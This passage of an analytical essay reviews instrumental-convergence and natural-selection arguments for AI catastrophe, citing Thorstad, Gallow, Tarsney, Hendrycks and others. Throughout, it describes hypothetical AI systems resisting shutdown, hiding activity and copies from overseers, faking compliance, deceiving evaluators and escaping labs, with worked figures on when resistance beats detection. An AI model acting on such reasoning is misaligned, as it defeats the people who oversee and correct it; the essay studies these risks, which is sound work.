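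He also doubts that the number of options matters as much as the theorem suggests. If the robot's corridor had a third door, leading to a sealed room with ten spots where the robot could only count sheep, ten of the 13 possible resting places would be in that room. The highest reward would then be there in ten out of every 13 assignments. By the same reasoning that predicted the robot would avoid shutdown, it would probably enter the sealed room and stay there.

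Thorstad calls his version of this room Dreamland. If AI systems would choose it, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat the ten spots as much the same, counting options is a poor guide to its behaviour. In that case, shutdown being only one option doesn't show that the agent will avoid it.

A further objection is that the number of rearrangements favouring an outcome does not show how likely that outcome is. Suppose that Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an AI system's goals may favour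 avoiding shutdown, but this matters only if training could easily have produced those goals.

In an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complains that the theorems assume little or nothing about the people who design AI systems. A forecast must account for the choices those people will make, so this is a serious objection to using the theorems alone as a forecast, though it does not show that designers will choose well.

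Some defenders avoid talking about goals and say that the danger lies in difficult tasks themselves. On this view, if someone picked a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some enormous scientific advance, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. But picking at random is also an assumption about how the system chooses. A system could reject every dangerous plan it found and keep looking, though it would then fail more often. The world determines how much more often it would fail, but whether it rejects dangerous plans in the first place depends on how it chooses.

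Counting plans could still give a good first guess. When gas fills two equal tanks connected by an open valve, almost every arrangement of the molecules puts about half of them in each tank. Anyone who closes the valve without looking will therefore trap about half the gas on each side, although a device that tracked every molecule could do otherwise. The count of dangerous plans is informative to the extent that training is like closing the valve without looking.

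### Desires drawn at random

Gallow concedes a lot to the defenders by assuming that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires and is perfectly rational in pursuing them. He then asks which choices she is likely to make.

If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. A critic on LessWrong objected that such cases are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. Gallow agreed and said he had started with the easy cases to convey the main ideas.

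When Sia has more acts to choose from, or faces a series of decisions, he finds three biases. He calls her biased towards a choice if she is more likely to make it than she would be if she picked among her options at random, even if she is still unlikely to make it.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has only one possible outcome, its value to Sia is the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. If it has many possible outcomes, its value is an average of theirs and tends to fall near the middle. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In one example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33.3% each without the bias.

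Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Her remaining bias is towards acts that give her more choices later.

This last result fits the robot in the corridor. The robot is as likely to prefer being off to staying at A as it is to prefer staying at A to being off, and the same is true for B. It is more likely to take the right door only because two of its three possible plans go through that door.

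Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. The preference for predictability might count against survival, since the future may be harder to predict with a new and disruptive agent in it. It might equally favour removing other agents, whose behaviour is also hard to predict. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

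His figures depend on the assumption that how much Sia values one outcome is independent of how much she values any other. Real agents would probably violate this assumption, because an agent that likes one kind of future will usually like similar futures too. His results are therefore more useful for showing how little follows from rationality alone than for predicting what a trained system will do.

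### When almost any agent would want more power

Tarsney defends part of the idea. On his definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and more. He argues that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction, because a destroyed agent has only one prospect left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same prospect by doing nothing.

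Some resources, such as money or computing capacity, may improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. In the ideal case, where they help with every possible goal, almost any agent that maximises expected value will choose them, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can settle every such choice. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. From one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. From another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each.

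An agent that is content with all but one of the four outcomes gets what it wants 100% of the time from the first position and 83% from the second. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes gets it 33% of the time from the first position and 50% from the second. We therefore can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent's potential power grows, because both of these agents would want the power to bring about any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they can expect to do well without it or would have to give up too much to seek it. It may be of little use for predicting the behavior of systems that have many strong rivals, as people and companies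 do. The chance of success on a large scale therefore affects whether a system will try to gain power, as well as what happens if it does.

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever topping they suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

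Tarsney also considers an AI system that dislikes seeking power for its own sake. If we knew nothing about an AI system's desires, we would have as much reason to expect an attraction to power as an aversion to it. But developers may know more than that, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. He writes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

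### The defenders' case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much stronger conclusion in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to care about a great many strange things, perhaps millions, rather than a single simple goal. If some of these preferences can never be fully satisfied, the system will always have a use for more resources. It would therefore still have a reason to survive after finishing an errand such as delivering the coffee.

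Yudkowsky and Soares also think the system would have no competing motive to hold it back. They expect that none of its preferences would be best fulfilled by people living happy and free lives, so it could do people enormous harm out of indifference, without wishing them any. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank depend on his caring about the people he would hurt, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to lack that concern.

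They expect a superintelligence to hide its activities until people can no longer stop it. It might run copies of itself where nobody would look, and hire people for small tasks that seem harmless on their own. In the shutdown example, this would reduce the 30% chance of detection to almost zero. They add that the system would have reason to hurry, because people might soon build a rival. This resembles the row of the table where a greater threat of shutdown makes resistance worthwhile even when detection is likely.

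Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a coalition of superintelligences would have the same reason as a single one to stop people building more. Its members, having agreed to divide the available resources, would not want to divide them again with newcomers. This is their reply to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check.

Proponents of the instrumental argument say that the dangerous strategies are useful for almost any goal. They allow for exceptions, such as a superintelligence that cares deeply about people. Their conclusion therefore depends on how likely developers are to produce such a system, and they believe that the goals of systems built with current methods are hard to predict or shape.

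Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have some undesirable goals, but says the argument needs much more than that. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal but threatens no one. To seek catastrophic power, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that the harm no longer mattered.

Thorstad tests Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks it odd to imagine a system wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

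The answer is good evidence that the model could recognise the objection, but weaker evidence about what the model would do, since a system can describe a moral reason without acting on it. Defenders rely on this difference when they appeal to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Thorstad grants that someone could argue that superintelligent systems will lack moral motivation, but says that this cannot be assumed without argument. The disagreement is largely about what training produces, and none of the theorems settles it.

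### How each premise could fail

The premises can fail separately, even for a single agent. In the wholesaler's case, any one of these facts would be enough to break the argument:

| Premise | A fact that would make it false of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| 1. It has goals that reach into the future. | It has already met its target and has no further work. |
| 2. Survival and power would help it achieve them. | Its replacement will pursue the same target with more skill. |
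| 3. It can recognise this. | It has no idea that the managers plan to replace it. |
| 4. Resistance or more power is worth the cost and risk. | The managers would probably notice a delay and remove it at once. |
| 5. Nothing else that it values outweighs the gain. | It cares more about being honest with the managers than about the target. |
| 6. Its attempt can succeed on a large scale. | It can delay one company's handover by three weeks and do nothing more. |

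## The selection argument, premise by premise

A single purchasing agent is enough to test the instrumental argument. The selection argument is about all the purchasing agents on the market and how they change over the years. It needs these premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Later systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some traits make a system last longer or spread faster than its rivals.
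4. This process shapes AI systems more strongly than their designers' intentions do.
5. It favours selfish traits.
6. Selfish traits in highly capable systems lead to catastrophe.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to the claim that natural selection acts on AI systems. Boudry and Friederich accept this claim but dispute Hendrycks's premises 4 and 5.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions a population must meet for natural selection to act on it. Its members must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must multiply faster than others. Hendrycks calls these conditions *variation*, *retention* and *differential fitness*. None of them involves genes, and he applies them to languages, legal systems and car designs as well as living things.

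One of his examples is the web browser. Browsers differed, each version built on the one before, and users moved to those that worked better, so the conditions can hold for software. Microsoft tried to protect Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it, but people stopped using it anyway because it was slow and insecure. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

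Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Variation would disappear if one laboratory found the secret of human-level intelligence, sold it cheaply to everyone and took over the market. He considers this scenario, with a laboratory whose researchers are all trustworthy, and calls it highly improbable.

Retention requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and they imitate their competitors, so even a system they train from scratch inherits a good deal from earlier ones. Hendrycks thinks that rapid progress does not threaten this condition, since each system can still resemble the one just before it. But Kenneth Harris (2026) writes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that once AI systems design their own successors, a system may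 have little in common with its parent.

Differential fitness is easy to find, since some AI products sell better than others. But Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of the condition, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires the trait itself to be part of the reason its owners leave more descendants. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent became common because its developer had the largest sales force, its habit of delaying handovers would become common too, but not because that habit was selected for.

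Meeting these conditions does not make something dangerous. Hendrycks points out that car designs evolve but are not agents, and that political parties evolve but cannot exist without people.

### Three places where selection acts

Selection could act on patterns of computation inside a single model during training, even without a market or rival companies. Training strengthens the patterns that help the model score well and weakens the rest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that training would preserve an influence-seeking pattern if it also helped the model score well.

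Selection could also act on products in a market, where customers keep some systems and drop others, and developers copy whatever sells. Hendrycks mainly defends this version, which is the one that explains the wholesaler's agent by its ancestry.

Finally, selection could act on systems that copy themselves without anyone's permission, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich accept the argument only for systems like these. Hendrycks expects the market to lead towards something similar, as AI systems take over developing new AI systems and the people who began the process lose influence over it.

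According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a related distinction in April 2026 between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think debates on AI safety have paid too little attention to the possibility that AI systems will evolve.

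Selection can spread different traits in different settings. Training favours whatever scores well, a market favours whatever makes customers renew, and a population of self-copying programs favours whatever copies itself fastest. Evidence that the market rewards products that are hard to remove would therefore not show that training produces influence-seeking, or that any system can copy itself.

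### Ten rounds of selection

Suppose half of all purchasing agents are compliant, with a fitness of 1.0, and half resist replacement, with a fitness of 1.1. A variant's share after each round is its previous share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. The average is 1.05 at the start, so the resistant variant's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in the first round, and it reaches 72% after ten rounds.

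People can reverse this by removing resistant systems. If they remove enough to cut the variant's fitness to 0.9, its share falls to 26% after ten rounds.

| What people remove in each round | Fitness of compliant systems | Fitness of resistant systems | Resistant share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.1 | 72% |
| 9% of resistant systems | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 18% of resistant systems | 1.0 | 0.9 | 26% |
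| 18% of all systems | 0.82 | 0.9 | 72% |

In the last row, people work hard but cannot tell the two variants apart. They reduce both by the same proportion, so the resistant variant's share grows as much as if they had done nothing. If people could recognise resistant systems, removing only 9% of them would be enough to stop that growth.

The length of a round depends on what is competing. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) put a cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, so ten rounds would take two and a half to ten years. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that eventually change themselves thousands of times an hour.

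These fitness values are invented, so the calculation cannot show which variant would do better in practice. If customers found resistant agents annoying and bought fewer of them, the resistant variant might start with a fitness below 1.0 and decline even if no one tried to remove it.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks defines selfishness by the spread of information, not by motives, and his definition covers a wide range of behaviour. He counts a system that says "ouch!" when someone tries to turn it off, whether or not it feels anything, because some people will then be reluctant to try again. He also counts a system that automates a job and puts people out of work, even if it has no idea what a human is. An AI system that makes sacrifices for similar systems is also selfish in this sense, like a bee that dies defending its hive and so helps to spread the genes it shares with its relatives.

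A shorter restatement of the argument, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), describes selfish traits more narrowly, as those that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". On the broader definition, selfish behaviour is whatever spreads a system's own information. Premise 5 is then close to true by definition, since selection favours what spreads, but premise 6 looks doubtful, because much of this behaviour is harmless. Boudry and Friederich note, for example, that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly manipulating breeders by giving the dogs floppy ears. If selfish behaviour must also come at people's expense, premise 6 is easier to believe, but premise 5 needs support, because selection may not favour such behaviour.

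Hendrycks offers reasons to expect the harmful kind. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system may seldom break the law, but it has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. He expects businesses that use systems like the second to outcompete the others.

He also argues that the processes that make animals cooperate will not protect people from AI systems. Animals may help those that can help them in return, but a system far more capable than any human would gain little from our help, just as people gain little from cooperating with ravens and seldom do it. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but Hendrycks expects a group made up only of AI systems to outcompete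 one that includes people.

Most of this reasoning concerns a time when people have little left to offer, so it does not show that selfish systems spread while people still choose which products to buy. Hendrycks puts more hope in good incentives, something like a conscience inside AI systems, and institutions that let cooperative agents band together against selfish ones.

### From selfish to catastrophic

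A market full of purchasing agents that are hard to replace would cost wholesalers money but would not be a catastrophe. Premise 6 also depends on what the systems can do and how much people have delegated to them.

Hendrycks describes two ways in which selfish traits could become catastrophic. In the first, which is gradual, AI systems become part of power grids, financial systems and people's private lives, and their owners stop checking the systems' work. People could become unable to do without a system even if no system intended this. In the second, the systems are intelligent enough to act selfishly on purpose. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where radiation spreads without planning how to get past the people containing it. A highly intelligent agent could foresee attempts to stop it and prepare for them.

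He also points out that gorillas and tigers are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on us because we are more intelligent. The comparison supports the claim that a more capable species can dominate a less capable one. It is not evidence that AI systems will want to dominate people, or that selection will make them behave as if they did.

### The domestication objection

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who shape animals deliberately by choosing which to mate, and unintentionally by favouring the ones they like. He then discussed natural selection, which happens without anyone choosing.

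All of these cases meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs, for example, vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. So we can't tell whether AI systems will become selfish just from the fact that they meet the conditions.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad meaning to argue that selection applies to AI systems. But they say his prediction of selfishness relies on a narrower meaning, in which selection is blind and unguided, and that only this kind of selection regularly produces selfish creatures.

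To make the contrast precise, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. In typical cases of Darwinian evolution, parents pass on small random changes to their offspring, and nobody guides the result.

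AI development differs from this in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals as well as from their own earlier products, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. People with some foresight also decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most and makes AI development a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

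By their definition, a population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. OpenAI's developers decided what to build after GPT-4. The model did not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Armies might select them for their ability to kill, as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting. The domestication objection removes a reason to expect selfishness by default, but safety then depends on what the people who select the systems want.

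### How far competition limits breeders

Hendrycks anticipated much of this in his appendix. He argues that the people formally in charge of AI development often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. A company that selects against selfish traits may end up with a less successful product, and a rival can sell a more selfish one. He concludes that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is not useful here, and that on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

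He adds that people may notice a bad trait too late. Once they depend on a system, replacing it with a safer one may be impractical, just as nobody can now switch off the internet and design a more secure one from scratch. In his view, anyone who thinks natural selection will be weak has to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that there will be little competition.

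This reply works only if safe systems are at a disadvantage in the market. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and an airline can lose its business after a disaster. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive lawsuits and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

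Hendrycks's evidence that competition erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but their developers understood them less well. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the later systems were more selfish.

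Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from aircraft and reactors. Engineers know how a reactor's core can melt and can design against it, but a general-purpose AI system has obscure inner workings and could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. They reply that breeders managed without knowing about DNA, but admit that breeders sometimes got unwelcome surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

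AI also differs from air travel in who bears the risk. A passenger who chooses an unsafe airline risks her own life, so she has good reason to choose carefully. A company that buys an AI system with selfish traits may profit from it while everybody shares the risk of losing control of it. Consumer choice is therefore a weaker safeguard for AI, and more depends on regulation.

The wholesaler's agent also resembles Darwin's middle case, in which breeders change a trait without meaning to. Customers renewed certain agents because removing them was a nuisance, but nobody was trying to produce agents that resist replacement. Foresight helps only with traits that somebody notices and has reason to oppose. We need evidence beyond the dog and airline examples to determine how strongly competition pushes developers to ignore such traits.

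### Hidden traits

If people select against selfish AI systems, an intelligent system may learn to hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this reasoning is close to circular, because a system has no reason to hide selfishness unless it is already selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, the deception would also have to continue over many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without developers responding effectively. They know of no convincing reason to expect this.

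The charge of circularity applies to deliberate deception, but traits can also be hidden without anyone intending it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of viruses that evolve new surface proteins and so evade the body's defences. Similarly, some resistant purchasing agents might happen to behave well in developers' tests. Developers would then remove the others, and the remaining agents would look more compliant than they were.

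The second part of the answer is harder to dismiss. Developers can change their tests when they discover a problem, and they can look for it in systems already in use. To persist, a concealed problem has to escape detection each time they do this.

### When AI systems go feral

An animal population *goes feral* when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could go feral by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Like Hendrycks, they would expect these systems to seek dominance and resist being turned off if this went on for many generations.

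Boudry and Friederich borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. He imagines a walled jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to build more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich cannot rule out that somebody might set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI systems might escape by accident.

Even without human control, AI evolution might not be blind. Systems intelligent enough to redesign themselves could plan their own development, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why they would leave it to chance. This would make the selection argument less relevant without making the systems any safer.

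Müller warned, in an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that evolving AI systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that AI is further from that situation than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest, but he agrees with them that the important question is who controls reproduction.

The comparison with domestic animals becomes less useful as AI improves. As The NESS (2026) observes, humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, so the history of breeding dogs and cattle offers little guidance on whether a breeder can keep control of a more capable creature.

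### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen read Hendrycks's paper and could not see why Hendrycks found it so convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that the paper relied on verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models.

He wanted a model to include two simple ideas. One was that, at least at first, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few people want a ruthless assistant, so selection may favour agreeable ones. The other was that contracts can reward an agent for serving its employer's interests. Economists know from studying human employees that such contracts often work tolerably well, even when the employee does less than the employer would like.

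Neither idea refutes Hendrycks, who already expected both real and apparent usefulness to help AI systems spread. But Cowen was right that we cannot tell from a verbal argument which effect would be stronger.

Kenneth Harris has since modelled AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. People therefore control fitness, as breeders do. Because a program's descendants may be very different from it, the model uses a branching tree of designs in which descent never returns to an earlier design.

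In this model, fitness need not rise, because each program might design a worse one. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if fitness also has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. Without such copies, a successful design can be lost as soon as it produces something different.

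Human control over which programs reproduce does not guarantee honesty. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception. This supports Hendrycks's worry about systems that merely appear useful, even under conditions that Boudry and Friederich would call domestication. However, the result depends on deception increasing fitness, and Harris suggests reducing that advantage by using objective tests instead of human judgement. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and does not let them adapt to how people behave.

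### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao come closer to Cowen's first idea by letting people favour the systems that help them. They study *lineages*, families of AI systems that share a design. Each system either spends some of its resources on providing a service to people or spends all of them on replicating itself. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed.

A lineage can gain from alignment because its members share weaknesses. A fault in their common software might disable all of them at once, and people may then restore the ones that have been helpful. Helping people thus works like insurance, in that it slightly disadvantages the lineage in ordinary times but benefits it after a disaster.

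Suppose that such a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle, and that helping people costs a system 5% of its resources. People give no rewards in ordinary times. The formula that Lo and Zhao derive then gives the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours:

| Helpful systems that people restore | Self-directed systems that people restore by mistake | A lineage's power to restore itself, relative to people's | Aligned share |
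|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | None | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | None | 28% |
| 100% | 0% | One-fifth | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | One-fifth | 3% |
| 75% | 25% | None | 0% |

Alignment does badly when people make mistakes, because self-directed systems then get help without earning it, and when systems can repair themselves, because they no longer need people. In this example, selection still favours some aligned behaviour if people make mistakes 10% of the time, or if a lineage has one-fifth as much power to restore itself as people have to restore it. If both are true, selection favours almost none. If people make mistakes 25% of the time, it favours none, even when systems cannot repair themselves.

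In the second row, if people also gave each system they favoured an ordinary reward worth at least 6.25% of its normal output, helping would bring a net benefit even in ordinary times, and selection would favour complete alignment. This supports Cowen's view that people's preferences could shape AI systems for the better. But the rewards must go mainly to the systems that help. If people give out rewards and repairs indiscriminately, selection favours zero alignment, however generous those are.

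Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed behaviour harms people, so their model cannot establish premise 6. It does show how premise 5 could be true in some conditions and false in others.

The results on punishment are less encouraging. Weak penalties do not deter self-directed behaviour, but when evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones can make faking compliance or escaping control a better strategy than complying. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, while everyone may share the benefit. People who leave the checking to others can then do better than those who do it, so the checking that kept AI systems helpful may disappear.

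## Whether both arguments need competition and a weak human veto

The instrumental and selection arguments may both depend on competitive deployment and on a weak human veto, but an argument can depend on a condition in more than one way. It may need the condition, as a fire needs oxygen, and fail if the condition is false. Or the condition may only make the harm more likely, as wind makes a forest fire more likely to reach a village. In that case, the argument survives without the condition but gives less reason for worry.

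Competition strengthens both arguments, but only the market version of the selection argument requires it. Both arguments need a weak human veto only when they predict catastrophe, since systems may try to resist people who are still able to stop them.

### One laboratory with no rivals

Suppose only one laboratory in the world can build advanced AI. It builds a single powerful agent and tells it to modernise the national electricity grid over ten years.

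If somebody shuts the agent down in the third year, it cannot finish the grid. It could also work faster with more money and computing capacity. So if the other premises of the instrumental argument are true, the agent has reason to resist shutdown and gather resources even if it has no rival.

Market selection, by contrast, has nothing to act on, since no customers are choosing between products and the agent has no ancestors.

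Some selection could still occur. Training might strengthen influence-seeking patterns inside the model, as Christiano suggested. The laboratory might also build a series of agents and keep the ones its staff found hardest to replace. Selection requires some systems to last longer than others, but they can all belong to the same owner.

Rivalry can even weaken the instrumental argument if the rivals are AI systems rather than companies. Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence is less useful for predicting the behaviour of systems with many strong rivals. Hendrycks makes a similar point about the standard example of a powerful AI system that takes over the world because it wants only to make paperclips. He thinks such a system would do badly among AI systems without that obsession. The grid agent has no competitors to hold it back, so the instrumental argument is strongest where market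 selection is absent.

### Copies that nobody released

Now suppose that every AI company has closed, but a program has escaped from a laboratory and is copying itself onto poorly protected computers. Nobody sells it or chooses to use it. Copying occasionally changes the program, and versions that are better at hiding or obtaining computing time leave more copies, so they become more common.

Selection therefore survives without any firms competing. The program needn't have goals either, any more than an ordinary computer virus does.

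Evasive copies can come to outnumber ordinary ones without taking anything from them. Suppose that ordinary copies increase by 10% a week and evasive ones by 20%, with plenty of computers for both. If each kind starts as half the population, evasive copies make up about 70% of the population after ten weeks, although the number of ordinary copies has also more than doubled. Once the spare computers run out, evasive copies can increase only by replacing ordinary ones.

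Hendrycks writes that natural selection "depends on competition" and that unprecedented coordination could prevent it. This is plausible for selection in a market, where companies could agree to stop copying one another's riskier products. But an agreement between companies would not constrain programs that had already escaped the companies' control.

An AI system could escape without anyone deciding to release it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world. Competition would still make escape more likely if it led laboratories to rush their security work.

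### Why anyone would release a dangerous agent

The instrumental argument explains why an agent might seek power, but not why people would build it and give it the opportunity. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. If engineers could not make aeroplanes that stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Nobody would make much money from a cleaning robot that killed its owners' cats. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

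He therefore worries less about systems that misbehave openly than about systems that behave well enough to be attractive products. Developers might release such a system because they misjudged it or because they expected to profit before trouble began.

Carlsmith lists seven reasons deployment might be attractive: profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping someone else from deploying first. Only the last two require a rival. A laboratory with no competitors might still connect its agent to the power grid because it wanted cheaper electricity and trusted its own tests.

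Competition can lead companies to take increasing risks. Time spent on safety slows a company down, so a company that would have been careful with a secure lead may take more risk when a rival is close. The rival then has reason to take more risk too.

In Hendrycks's military example, commanders believe that handing more decisions to AI systems carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they are certain to lose the war if the enemy does this and they don't. They may well accept the 10% risk. If both sides reason this way, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

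Companies may also accept too much risk because they would suffer only part of the harm if they fail. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which harm many people besides those who profit from them. Even small risks add up across companies. If 50 companies each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is almost 40%.

He does not claim that competition always has this effect. Drug companies compete to be first to market without a general collapse in safety standards, perhaps because regulators and courts punish carelessness. In the instrumental argument, then, competition is one of several explanations for why people would release a dangerous agent, and how strong an explanation it is depends on what else constrains them.

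### What could end competition

If competition is an important part of the danger, it matters whether people could stop it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

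Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give their users an advantage. States could do the same by coordinating closely. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it pleased.

If competition would prevail whenever all three conditions were absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their joint absence. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 70% chance that states then fail to coordinate, and a 60% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. Multiplying these gives a minimum of about 34%. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, but he argues that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will arise.

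History also gives some reason to doubt that competition always determines what societies do. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make their economies more competitive. He suspects that countries may not always be able to ignore competition in this way, partly because economic growth must eventually slow.

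He also suggests that highly capable AI systems with stable goals could make decisions and enforce laws, helping people choose their future. This would address the selection argument by suppressing competition, but it would put those systems in a position much like the grid agent's, where the instrumental argument applies most strongly. A world government that ended the race between laboratories could still lose control of the one agent it kept.

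### How a stronger veto changes both calculations

The table shows the earlier shutdown calculation for a single agent alongside the fitness calculation for a market. It keeps the figures from both and varies only how often people catch resistance and stop the system responsible. Compliant systems have a fitness of 1.0 throughout.

| Chance that people catch and stop resistance | Value of complying | Value of resisting | Fitness of resistant systems | Resistant share after ten rounds |
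|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 93 | 1.10 | 72% |
| 5% | 80 | 88.1 | 1.045 | 61% |
| 10% | 80 | 83.2 | 0.99 | 47% |
| 15% | 80 | 78.3 | 0.935 | 34% |
| 30% | 80 | 63.6 | 0.77 | 7% |

Resistance benefits the agent and spreads through the market when people catch none of it, but when they catch 15% of it, the agent does better to comply and resistant systems become rarer. A reader who expects people to catch that much should therefore be less confident in both arguments.

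The two calculations can reverse at different detection rates. When people catch 10% of resistance, resistant systems slowly disappear, but an agent that worked out its own interests would still resist. People might therefore have enough control to stop a habit of resistance from spreading but not enough to deter an agent that plans. With other invented numbers, the habit could spread even though a planning agent would not resist.

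In both calculations, people discourage resistance only if they treat compliant systems better than resistant ones, so shutting systems down often is not enough for good control.

Resistance also has no advantage if people never intervene. An agent in no danger of shutdown gets 100 by complying and 95 by resisting, and a product gains nothing from being hard to remove if customers never remove products. Under both arguments, we should therefore expect the most resistance when people sometimes shut systems down but can't reliably catch the ones that resist. An agent that nobody ever stops could still gather resources unopposed.

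Neither argument can show a risk of catastrophe if people remain able and willing to stop any AI system. This is partly true by definition, since permanent human disempowerment includes losing that ability. It is more informative to ask how people would lose the veto they have now.

### A veto that an agent wants to weaken

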